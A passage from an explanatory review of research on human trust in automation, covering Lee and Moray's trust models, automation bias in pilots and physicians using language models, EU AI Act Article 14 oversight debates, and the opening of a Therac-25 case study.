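Experiments have given little support to Muir's stages. She and Moray found nearly the reverse order, with faith mattering early and predictability later. Lee and See's explanation is that operators had read what the equipment was for before they saw it work, so they had little except faith to rely on. But Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

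### How trust changes from trial to trial

Lee and Moray wanted to know how long a fault affects trust. They fitted an equation in which trust depends on earlier trust as well as on what the plant has just done:

T(t) = φ1·T(t−1) + A1·P(t) + A1·φ2·P(t−1) + A2·F(t) + A2·φ3·F(t−1) + a(t)

- T(t) is the trust rating on the current trial, and T(t−1) is the rating on the trial before.
- P is the plant's performance, from 0 to 100%.
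- F is the size of the fault. It is 0 if there is no fault, and codes 1 to 4 stand for faults of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%.
- A1 and A2 are the weights of performance and faults.
- φ1 is the share of the previous trust rating that carries over.
- φ2 and φ3 adjust for the previous trial's performance and fault, whose effects are already partly included in the previous trust rating.
- a(t) is random variation that the other terms do not explain.

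Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray both reviewed, give the fitted numbers. With the brackets multiplied out and the random term omitted, the equation becomes:

trust now = 0.57 × last trust + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × last performance − 0.74 × fault now + 0.296 × last fault

Suppose the plant has run at 80% for some time without a fault (the performance figures are invented). The equation gives a steady trust rating of 9.1. On the next trial, a pump develops a 30% fault (coded 3) and performance falls to 60%. The fault lowers trust by 2.2 points and the drop in performance lowers it by another 1.2, leaving a rating of 5.7. The pump then works normally again.

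| Trial | Fault code | Performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 80% | 9.1 |
| Fault | 3 | 60% | 5.7 |
| 1 after | 0 | 80% | 8.3 |
| 2 after | 0 | 80% | 8.6 |
| 3 after | 0 | 80% | 8.8 |
| 4 after | 0 | 80% | 9.0 |

Most of the lost trust returns as soon as the pump recovers, but some of the loss lingers. If the fault continued and performance stayed at 60%, trust would settle at about 3.7. If the operator learned to work around the fault and brought performance back to 80%, trust would settle at about 6.0, even though the pump was still faulty. This fits Lee and See's account of lasting faults, in which trust declines until operators understand the fault and learn to cope with it.

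The equation describes only one experiment. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, object that Lee and Moray do not explain why trust should be a simple sum of these terms, and that anyone who applies the equation elsewhere has to redefine performance and faults. The equation can also give impossible results. For a plant that always ran perfectly, the trust rating would eventually reach 11.4 on a scale that stops at 10.

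Another weakness of the equation is that a gain in performance raises trust by as much as an equal loss lowers it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reviews several studies in which failures affected trust much more than successes did. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a model that switches between several linear equations, so that trust can fall faster than it rises.

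In the experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust in automation more than a large but constant one. People were also willing to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 20% too little by setting it higher, but not for one whose error changes from one minute to the next. These results suggest that people care about how well they can predict and correct a machine, as well as how often it is right.

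### Trust minus self-confidence

Trust alone did not determine when operators used the automatic controllers. In 1994 Lee and Moray reported that use depended on the difference between an operator's trust in the controller and confidence in running the process by hand:

leaning towards automation = trust − self-confidence

Suppose two operators both rate their trust in an automatic pump at 7. One rates her ability to control it by hand at 5, a difference of +2, so she will tend to leave it on automatic. The other rates his ability at 9, a difference of −2, so he will tend to switch to manual. He trusts the pump as much as she does, though someone who saw only their choices might conclude that he distrusts it.

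The full model also allowed for each operator's habitual preference for manual or automatic control. In his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) reports that the model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. In a further experiment, these preferences corresponded to operators' general attitudes to automation.

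Self-confidence here is a form of personal control, because it concerns what the operator can do. It can be mistaken. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. They also describe a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

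Danger may also affect reliance. Raeth and Reising cite Victor Riley's suggestion that people rely less on automation when errors could have severe consequences and it has already proved unreliable. In one of Riley's experiments, danger did not affect trust until after the second failure. On this basis, Raeth and Reising added a danger term to Lee and Moray's equation when adapting it for fighter pilots. They tested their version only in computer simulations, and they acknowledged that some of their extensions had no experimental data behind them. Their model is therefore not evidence that judgements of risk affect trust, though the idea is plausible.

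Because people learn about a machine partly by using it, small differences in trust can grow. Lee and See note that an operator who switches a pump to manual control no longer sees how well the automatic controller would have done. Someone who starts with slightly more trust may leave it on, watch it succeed and trust it more. A slightly warier colleague may switch it off after its first fault and never find out that someone has repaired it. Two people can therefore hold opposite opinions of the same machine even if both reason soundly from what they have seen.

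### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that reason. A broker might trust an order program because it has entered 1,000 orders correctly, because he knows it checks every order against a price limit, or because its makers designed it for small orders like his.

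Trust based on only one of these is fragile. If the broker knows only the program's record, a bad week removes his only reason to trust it. If he also understands its method, he may be able to trace the bad week to one unusual kind of order and keep using the program for other orders.

Process comes closest to perceived controllability. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) links process to understandability, a person's ability to form a mental model of the system and predict its behaviour. Prediction is one part of controlling a delegate. Dekarske and Joshi found in earlier work that people gave higher trust ratings to automated searchers whose movements were easier to understand, although the searchers' methods also affected how many targets they found.

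The match is still loose. Lee and See count predictability as part of performance, because people can learn to predict a machine just by watching it. Purpose is closer to Samuel's argument that a machine has only the intentions its makers gave it. None of the three kinds of information includes whether anyone could stop the machine in time.

### Calibration

Trust is useful only if it roughly matches the machine's capabilities, a match that Lee and See call calibration. People who trust a machine too much may misuse it, and those who trust it too little may reject it when it would have helped them.

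Calibration is hard to measure because trust and reliability are expressed in different units. If an operator rates her trust at 7 out of 10 and the machine is right 95% of the time, these figures don't show whether she trusts it too much or too little. Researchers can instead ask people to estimate reliability as a percentage, but this estimate is a belief that may support trust, not trust itself.

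Researchers can also measure how much a person's trust changes when a machine's capability does, which Lee and See call resolution. If a machine's success rate falls from 99% to 70% and the operator's trust rating falls only from 8 to 7.5, her resolution is poor, whatever her average level of trust.

Operators also need to match their trust to each part of a machine and to its condition at the time. An operator with good functional specificity can trust the heater but not the pump. With good temporal specificity, her trust in the pump reflects its current condition rather than its average over the past year.

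An operator may know exactly how often a machine fails and trust it accordingly, yet still be unable to stop it when it does. But trusting a controllable machine too much can make it harder to control in practice, because the operator may not be watching when it needs correcting.

### Trusting a machine and trusting a person

Much of the research on trust in machines borrows from research on trust between people, and Lee and See list several reasons to be cautious about doing so. A person has intentions, while a machine at most embodies those of its designers. People may still attribute motives to a machine if it talks. Trust between people also runs in both directions. A clerk may work carefully to keep a broker's trust, but the broker's opinion of an order program doesn't affect how the program works.

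In a 2000 study using a pasteurisation plant, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues let some operators hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, and let others hand it to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump for everyone, so the two groups differed only in what they believed was running it.

Operators' trust fell quickly when the delegate did badly, whether they thought it was a machine or a person. But trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when they thought it was a machine. When they thought it was a person, they were also more likely to hand over the pump if they believed that person saw them as untrustworthy. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it with a machine.

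This experiment held the delegate's behaviour constant, so its design would also suit a direct test of whether people find machines easier to control.

### The perfect automation schema

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues studied how people used human and automated aids in a visual detection task. In 2002 they proposed that people expect a machine to be almost perfect but know that humans make mistakes. Under this explanation, now known as the perfect automation schema, an error reduces people's trust in a machine more than their trust in a person.

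Suppose a broker expects a program to enter 99 of every 100 orders correctly and a clerk to enter 90. If each gets 88 right, the program has fallen 11 orders short of his expectations and the clerk only 2. He may think worse of the program, although they did equally well. This could be one cause of algorithm aversion, at least where people have seen the algorithm fail.

Dzindolet's participants tended to say they preferred the automated aid, but Lee and See report that the participants were more likely to neglect it than a human aid. So people's opinion of machines in general may be a poor guide to how they treat a particular machine after it makes a mistake.

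The schema is a belief about performance rather than control, but it could affect how controllable a machine seems. Someone who expects a machine to be almost perfect has little reason to ask who would correct it. Their confidence could stay high until the first failure and then collapse, without their ever having considered how controllable the machine was.

### Tests of the schema

An experiment by Ewart de Visser and colleagues partly supports the schema. Participants guessed the next number in a pattern, with suggestions from a computer, an animated character or a human. Trust fell as the suggestions became less reliable, but it fell less when the adviser was more human-like.

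Three online experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2022 produced contrary evidence. Participants judged loan applications, simulated X-ray scans or containers at a chemical plant. They received advice said to come from an experienced colleague, an AI that had learned from data or a decision support system with a fixed algorithm, but the researchers had prepared the same advice for all three. Half the participants received one obviously wrong recommendation out of 10, such as a full loan for an applicant with no job and heavy debts. The table shows participants' average trust at the end of the experiment, on a scale from 0 to 100.

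| Task | Participants | Colleague | AI | Fixed algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 281 | 85 | 76 | 78 |
| X-ray scans | 268 | 83 | 66 | 70 |
| Chemical containers | 274 | 79 | 67 | 67 |

Participants trusted the colleague most in every task. The bad recommendation reduced trust, although the drop in the loan task could have been due to chance. Participants did not forgive the colleague more readily than the machines. The researchers suggested calling this pattern an "imperfect automation schema".

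The results may differ from earlier work partly because these participants had an expert adviser, while the human advisers in earlier studies often had no special knowledge. The researchers also told everyone that their adviser was more than 90% reliable, which may have removed most of the difference in expectations between machine and human that the schema depends on. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people do not always trust machines more than human experts, but a weaker test of how people react when a machine they expected to be perfect fails.

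Participants also underestimated how reliable the advice was. It was right at least 90% of the time, but they estimated its reliability at 85% in the loan task, 77% in the X-ray task and 75% in the chemical task. They underestimated it even when they had seen no errors.

The preference for the colleague disappeared when the researchers asked participants whether they would like to be judged solely by such an adviser. In the loan task, willingness averaged 3.9 on a seven-point scale for the fixed algorithm, 3.7 for the AI and 2.8 for the human. All three averages are below the midpoint of 4, so people were reluctant to be judged by any of them alone. The researchers suggest that people thought machines would be more objective. Loan applicants also cannot reject a decision as they could reject advice, and this loss of personal control may make a human judge's biases seem more threatening.

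In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues compared several ways of losing someone's trust. They gave 44 people $50 each to invest over five rounds in a partner who collected boxes in a virtual maze. The partner was either a person or a small robot. In the third and fourth rounds, the partner ran into buildings, returned less money than promised or collected boxes that only the partner could profit from. Investors received the same amount back in each case, so only the apparent reason for that amount differed.

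Clumsy running damaged the partner's reputation for ability more than the other two kinds of violation did. The robot did not lose more trust than the human after any kind of violation, and over time participants risked more money on the robot. Each of the six combinations of partner and violation had only about seven participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

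The schema probably applies only to some people in some situations. Whether people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after an error seems to depend on what they expected of the machine, and on whether they compare it with an expert or with someone who knows no more than they do.

### Systems that learn or change with an update

Researchers designed most of these methods for equipment that worked the same way until it broke. A language model may change when its developer updates it, and an AI agent may behave differently because it has kept a record of earlier work.

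Telling people that a machine learns may not affect their trust much. In the 2022 experiments, participants trusted the AI and the fixed algorithm about equally, although the researchers had described only the AI as having learned its parameters with neural networks. But that description was brief, and the researchers collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a conversational AI. In the 2026 experiment by Reani and colleagues, people trusted an AI financial adviser more when it seemed more human-like. An update could change how human-like an adviser seems without making its advice any better or worse.

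In the pasteurisation experiments, the closest equivalent to an update is the fault that began without warning and continued. Lee and See give a software bug as an example of a lasting failure. Operators adjusted to such faults fairly quickly because they saw the plant's output on every trial. If only performance changes, and the change is permanent, Lee and Moray's equation implies that about half of the eventual adjustment in trust happens on the first trial and more than 90% by the fourth. Someone who checks one in 20 of a language model's answers would need about 80 answers to check four. If the developer updates the model again before then, the user's trust may never fully adjust to the version in use.

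A single rating also suits a pump better than it suits a language model. The same model may write a good letter, invent a legal case and make a small arithmetic mistake in one afternoon, and an update may improve one ability and worsen another. The operators in the plant could tell which controller had failed, but a language model's user sees only one conversation window and one product name, which makes it much harder to trust each function separately (functional specificity).

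Some questions on trust scales may also change their meaning when asked about AI. Dekarske and colleagues asked 80 people how familiar they were with an automated searcher's strategy, which is a sensible question when the searcher moves back and forth in rows. Someone who says they are familiar with a language model may mean only that they have used it a lot, because neither they nor its developer can state the rules it follows. Alarcon and colleagues used a scale with the item "The runner really looks out for what is important to me". People who agreed with this about an AI agent might be crediting it with good intentions or thinking of the company that trained it.

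Trust scales can still measure a person's overall attitude to such a system at one moment. When the researchers repeated part of the X-ray task from the 2022 experiments, answers to their single question about trust correlated at 0.84 with scores on a widely used trust questionnaire, and both measures ranked human and machine advisers in the same order. But such a high correlation also suggests that the questionnaire mostly measures general opinion and does not separate how well people think a system performs from how well they think they understand it.

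To find out whether trust is calibrated when a system changes, researchers would need to record the version and the task, measure how well that version does the task, and ask users to rate their trust before and after an update. They would also need to ask separately how controllable the system seems. A user could reasonably trust a new version more because it makes fewer errors, but find it less controllable because the remaining errors aren't the ones they had learned to look for.

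## Automation bias in people who supervise machines

Because a person will be there to step in, companies often use machines they do not fully trust. People believe machines are controllable largely because this person is there. If a broker has a clerk review a program's orders, the broker can judge the danger only as well as he can guess how often the clerk will catch a mistake. Researchers have measured how often people in the clerk's position catch mistakes, first in simulated cockpits and more recently among physicians who consult language models.

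A supervisor can make two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a clerk overlooks a duplicate order because the program raised no alert. A commission error is following a machine's wrong output, either without checking it or despite other evidence, as when the clerk cancels a good order because the program recommended it.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

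Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did the same monitoring job with and without an automated aid. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced each event and recommended a response.

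The eight trials contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned participants that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. Participants could therefore have avoided every error by checking the gauges and the map. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

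| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what remains after subtracting the other two figures from the total.)

People without the aid missed 3% of the six unannounced events, while people with it missed 41%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

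In the study by Skitka and colleagues, people with the aid did better over all 100 events than people without it. They gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it was wrong. Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but that is true only of the events the aid got wrong. Someone who obeyed the aid every time would have got 88 events right, so the people supervising it added less than one correct response in 100.

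Participants underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so their errors did not come from thinking too highly of it. However, participants who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them offload responsibility for watching the gauges and the map, made more errors. Each belief correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and at around 0.6 with commission errors. Participants answered the questions after the trials, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

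The participants were also students working for course credit, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as flight crews. Professional pilots have far more practice at checking instruments and far more reason to do it. But in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), pilots in airline-style cockpits with computer displays still made errors of both kinds, and those who explained their decisions afterwards tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared.

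### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how the consistency of a machine's reliability affects the people monitoring it. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for engine faults, and they had to catch any fault the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures.

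When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the pattern of reliability. The supervisors in the first condition could therefore have seen the failures, but they were busy with something else. This difficulty in the 1993 experiments differs from the one Bainbridge described, which was that nobody can watch a quiet display for long.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. A person with several tasks gives most attention to those that will go badly without it, usually the manual ones, and less to a machine that has worked so far. Usually nothing goes wrong as a result, so the decision seems right and the person checks the machine even less often. They may check it more often for a while after a failure, but only if they notice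 the failure.

Omission errors follow directly from this, since a person who relies on alerts has stopped looking for problems the alerts miss. Commission errors may occur because a supervisor accepts a recommendation without looking at the other evidence, or because they look at the evidence without taking it in. The pilots who remembered signs that were not there seem closer to the second case.

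Checking a reliable machine less often can be sensible. An operator would waste time by checking a pump that almost never fails as often as one that fails daily, and even an operator who divided their attention perfectly would miss some failures. A missed failure is therefore weak evidence of complacency unless the researcher knows how much checking the machine needed. But a company that describes its human supervisor as a safeguard needs to know how many failures that person will miss, even if they are not to blame.

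### Why experience and training do not cure it

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and novices show complacency, and simple practice does not overcome it. This is to be expected if complacency depends on how people divide their attention, because practice does not give them more attention, and practice with a reliable machine mostly gives them more experience of it being right. Alberdi (2009) argues that the word "over-reliance" is misleading because it suggests a faulty attitude that training or a new procedure could correct, when these do not address all the causes.

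Experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
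|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread most of those mammograms. The difference between the two columns slightly exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures on the left. The product was also fictional, and the radiologists had used it for only 50 cases. They might soon have lost confidence in a real product that was wrong as often.

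*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested whether AI advice would sway medical experts as they judged if the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue image was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they gave up a correct earlier judgement for the AI's wrong one 38 times, or about 7%. That share includes assessments in which the AI was right, so it is not comparable with the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed. On another 29 occasions, the AI's advice led the experts to correct a mistake. Switches to a wrong answer were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

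The choice of participants also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias gave experts a task from their own work. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies may have come from participants who had no reason to review the AI's advice properly. That probably explains part of the bias, but the radiologists showed it even though their task was familiar.

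### How accuracy can rise while the check weakens

An example with invented numbers illustrates a pattern in Skitka's results. Suppose a clerk judges 1,000 cases, and an aid gives the wrong answer on 100 of them. Working alone, the clerk gets 800 cases right, including 70 of the 100 that the aid gets wrong. With the aid, he gets 910 right, but only 30 of those 100.

| | Clerk alone | Aid alone | Clerk with the aid |
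|---|---|---|---|
| 900 cases where the aid is right | 730 | 900 | 880 |
| 100 cases where the aid is wrong | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Total right | 800 | 900 | 910 |

Accuracy has risen from 80% to 91%, and the clerk and the aid together do better than either alone. But these totals don't show a manager how much worse the clerk now does on the 100 cases the aid gets wrong. He could judge 70 of them correctly by himself, but with the aid he catches only 30 of its errors. He also overrules the aid in 20 cases where it was right, so his supervision adds only 10 correct answers. If he had gone on judging those 100 cases as well as before, the total would have been 950 correct answers instead of 910.

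Whether the aid does more good than harm depends on what the errors cost. Alone, the clerk makes 170 errors among the 900 cases and 30 among the 100. With the aid he makes 20 and 70. If an error in the second group does *k* times as much harm as one in the first, the two arrangements are equally harmful when

170 + 30k = 20 + 70k

which gives k = 3.75. The aid reduces total harm unless the cases that it gets wrong are, on average, about four times as serious as the others. They could be, for example if a medical aid fails mostly on rare and dangerous diseases.

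The weaker check also distorts judgements of risk. To estimate how many of the machine's errors will get through, a manager might test the clerk without the machine, see that he gets 70 of the 100 hard cases right, and expect 30 uncaught errors in every 1,000 cases. The actual number is 70. The manager knows exactly how often the machine is wrong and has measured the clerk's ability correctly, but he wrongly assumes that the clerk will use that ability when the machine has already supplied an answer.

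### Physicians and faulty advice from language models

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of this assumption for physicians who use ChatGPT. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. Half the physicians had error-free recommendations, while the other half had recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

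*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with faulty advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Participants' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

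These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the wrong advice in the other cases did not lower scores on these three, it lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where it appeared. The loss occurred even though the physicians were free not to consult ChatGPT and their training had covered its faults. The trial had no untrained group, however, so it did not measure how much the training helped.

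It also had no group working without AI, so some of the difference could be because good advice helped, not because bad advice did harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure their accuracy without AI as a baseline. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, and incorrect advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

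Physicians do not always defer to a language model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. If the physicians had copied its answers, they would have scored about as well as it did, so they must have disregarded a good deal of sound advice.

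Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with actual patients, in which physicians wrote notes with or without a chatbot's help. An algorithm could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They take this as strong evidence that the physicians did not just adopt the chatbot's content. The result is reassuring, but the researchers planted no errors in the chatbot's output, so physicians who would have accepted any advice could have written the same notes as those who agreed because the advice was good.

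The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, which fits the trials fairly well. A company therefore cannot use a figure from a published experiment to estimate how often its own staff will catch an error.

### Attempts to make supervisors check

Supervisors may fail partly because they do not know why a machine recommends something, but giving them explanations has had mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security audits, summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. For example, if a program flags an order for exceeding the client's limit of £5,000, a clerk can check this in seconds. If it flags the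 order as unusual for this client, he has to review the whole account to check, and may instead take the explanation as a sign of competence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also notes that explanations occasionally raise people's trust in wrong recommendations.

Another remedy, a type of cognitive forcing function, makes people reach their own decision before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that cognitive forcing functions reduce over-reliance. Deciding first helps because it makes people look at the evidence, but it does not fully protect a correct judgement. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still sometimes abandoned them. The requirement also takes time. A clerk who has to judge every order before seeing the program's answer does all the work he did before the company bought the program, so his employer will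 be tempted to drop the requirement.

Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who *felt* accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable, so the feeling may not have caused the checking.

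Skitka ran a further experiment with 144 students to test the effects of a second crew member, three kinds of training and a displayed reminder. Some students flew alone and others flew in pairs, with the co-pilot helping to monitor the instruments while doing multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 (31%) of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and working in pairs made no significant difference. If two people each missed 31% of the events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, and 48 crews of each kind would probably have been enough to detect an improvement that large. But crew members shared a screen and an aid, and each may have relied on the other. A second person who works separately, without seeing the first person's answer, might do better.

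The training had a limited effect. Students told that they *must* verify the aid's instructions did not make significantly fewer commission errors than students told only that they *could*, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect. Explaining automation bias did help. Students who had learned about both types of error made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they made no fewer omission errors. A wrong instruction can remind people of the danger they were taught about, whereas nothing appears on the screen to remind them when the aid fails to announce an event.

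*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint published in June 2026, reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious, deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

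The researchers derived the rating and the light from three language models of different families, so the nudge showed physicians which cases needed care as well as reminding them to be careful. It may be the most practical of these remedies, because it directs limited attention to where a mistake is likely. But it adds a second machine to supervise the first, and if all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green when the physician most needs a warning. The supervising machine can also rely too much on other software. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether a language model that audits software relies too much on reassuring reports from its own tools, and tests some of the remedies that researchers have tried on people.

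### Article 14 and false assurance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

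The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The most successful training in Skitka's second experiment roughly amounted to making people aware of automation bias, and it reduced one type of error by about a third but left the other unchanged. Article 14 does not specify what share of a system's errors the overseer has to catch. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, it generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The separation matters because a co-pilot at the same screen helped little.

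In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies can do harm. He compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with the evidence on how people perform it, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The policies then give a false sense of security, because an agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm on the grounds that an official has the final say, and can blame the official when something goes wrong. Perrow described how organisations blamed operators for the failings of equipment the operators had not designed, and on Green's account an oversight rule could write that arrangement into law.

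*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment that supports the first half of his argument. Giving people a risk score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions, because participants anchored on the score. The second half, that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt worse algorithms, is harder to establish because it requires knowing what the agencies would have adopted without the rules. But the mechanism is the same as in the worked example above, where a manager relies on a check that is much weaker than he thinks.

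Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. He does not conclude that machines should decide alone. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are unreliable but is more hopeful about oversight itself. He suggests treating overseers as democracies treat officials, with duties to give reasons, collective decisions and outside review. Both Green and Laux expect little from one person supervising a machine.

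Another reply is that oversight can have purposes besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles for the human overseer, including respecting the dignity of those affected and making somebody accountable. A woman whose insurer refuses her claim may reasonably want a person to hear her case, even if that person rarely disagrees with the program. This is a good reason to keep the person, but it doesn't entitle the insurer to report a lower risk of error.

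In defence of Article 14, the Act also has separate requirements for risk management, testing and accuracy, and it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Green's objection is weaker against a rule that also demands a good system than against one that relies on the overseer to make up for a bad one. How much protection the overseer adds would still be unknown, but an organisation could find out by occasionally inserting known errors and counting how many its staff catch under ordinary working conditions.

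Such a test is easiest when a human is "in the loop", meaning that a person approves each decision. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and one "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. The last arrangement can cover far more decisions, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that it reveals harm to individuals late. All three were designed for systems that give a person an output. An AI agent that carries out a long series of actions may never present one, and a supervisor who wants to check its work has to choose which of several hundred steps to look at.

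## What accidents and deployed systems show

Accident investigators can sometimes read the risk assessment an organisation made before the accident. They can then see what the organisation believed about control, how that belief affected its estimate of the danger, and whether the belief was true. Experiments seldom show all three for a machine in real use.

Three older cases are fairly well documented: the Therac-25 radiation machine, the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian. The software that failed in the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX did not learn, so those two cases are evidence about automation in general, not about systems that learn.

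### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built an earlier model with separate hardware that stopped the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. In the Therac-25, AECL left much of this work to software. It assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors and that software does not wear out as a motor does, which is true but does not rule out design errors that are present from the first day.

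AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety in 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the analysis excluded any errors left in the software and treated the computer only as hardware that might break. AECL put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong beam energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number. Yet the machine relied almost entirely on software for safety, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a Wilfrid Laurier University course page. AECL's confidence in the software therefore led it to leave the most important risk out of the analysis, not just to underestimate it.

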